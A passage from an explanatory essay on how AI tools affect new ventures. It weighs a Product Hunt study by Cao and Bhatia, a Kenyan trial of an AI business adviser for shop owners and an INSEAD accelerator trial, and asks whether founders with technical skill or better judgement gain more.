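The rise in launches is less than half the 42% in the first version, which compared the site's own broad categories. The new launches were also weaker. If AI drew in extra ventures without changing the others, the extra ones in the partly automated group were a bit under 60% as likely to last a year as earlier ventures (11/19). As the entry threshold predicts, more ideas were tried and a smaller share succeeded.

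Cao and Bhatia conclude that AI adds lasting ventures only where it can't do the whole job. If customers can build a product themselves by asking an AI for it, they have little reason to buy it. This reasoning makes sense, but the figures don't establish the conclusion. The estimated 5% gain for fully automated products has a margin of error from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 16%, so the true gain could be as large as for other products.

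The evidence on founders is stronger. Where AI could build part of the product, the number of lasting ventures rose only among teams where someone had a degree or a recent job in science, engineering or a similar field. The difference between these teams and the rest is very unlikely to be due to chance. Management experience seems to matter less. The gain looked larger for technical founders who came from junior or executive jobs than for those from middle management, but these differences could be due to chance.

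Cao and Bhatia studied AI's effect on existing companies by following 2,506 ventures that had launched by mid-2022. On average, AI made no clear difference to their website visits. But where AI could build part of the product, visits more than doubled for companies with engineers making up more than 57% of their staff. These companies were no more likely to survive than before, and their staff may have shrunk. Only about a quarter of the sample had that many engineers, and visits are very unevenly spread across sites, so a few fast-growing sites could account for much of the increase.

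"Lasting" is also a low bar here, because a site counts if it has any recorded visits a year after launch. The 11% rise is in the number of survivors, so it can't show whether the largest ventures became larger.

### Whether the gains go to founders who choose well

The Kenyan trial and the Product Hunt study fit the idea that AI helps people more if they can already tell good options from bad. A strong shop owner could pick out the useful suggestions from the AI adviser, which gave about two dozen on average. An engineer can spot problems in AI-written code. The INSEAD trial fits less well, since startups with a head start or a technical founder gained no more than the rest.

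The Kenyan and INSEAD results may differ because the trials gave people different things. The Kenyan owners received AI and had to work out for themselves which of its advice to use. At INSEAD everybody had AI, and the workshops taught some of the judgement about where to use it. If founders can learn that judgement from a few hours of case studies, those who lack it have more to gain from being taught. Camuffo's trials, in which a short course changed which ideas founders dropped, also suggest that founders can learn to choose better.

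But the founders in the two trials were also very different. An accelerator had admitted the INSEAD startups, so even those with no customers may have had founders who were good at choosing among options. The trial's traction score wouldn't measure that skill. It is quite possible that AI helps anyone above a certain level of skill, and that nearly everyone at INSEAD was above it while half of the Kenyan owners were below.

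If judgement is scarce and hard to teach, cheap AI should widen the gap between ventures' outcomes, as A/B testing seems to have done by producing both more websites with few visitors and more with many. If a few workshops can teach it, the gap should close as good examples spread, and the founders who gain now are benefiting partly from being early.

None of this evidence covers the few most successful ventures, which matter most to investors. A Kenyan shop is still small after its earnings rise 15%. The best tenth of startups after ten weeks in an accelerator may not be the best tenth after ten years, and experienced venture partners could hardly rank their own deals.

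Engineers' advantage may also not last. Cao and Bhatia studied launches up to 2024, and they expect AI to take over more of the difficult parts of development. As it does, products will move from the group AI can partly build to the group it can build almost entirely, where having a technical founder made no clear difference.
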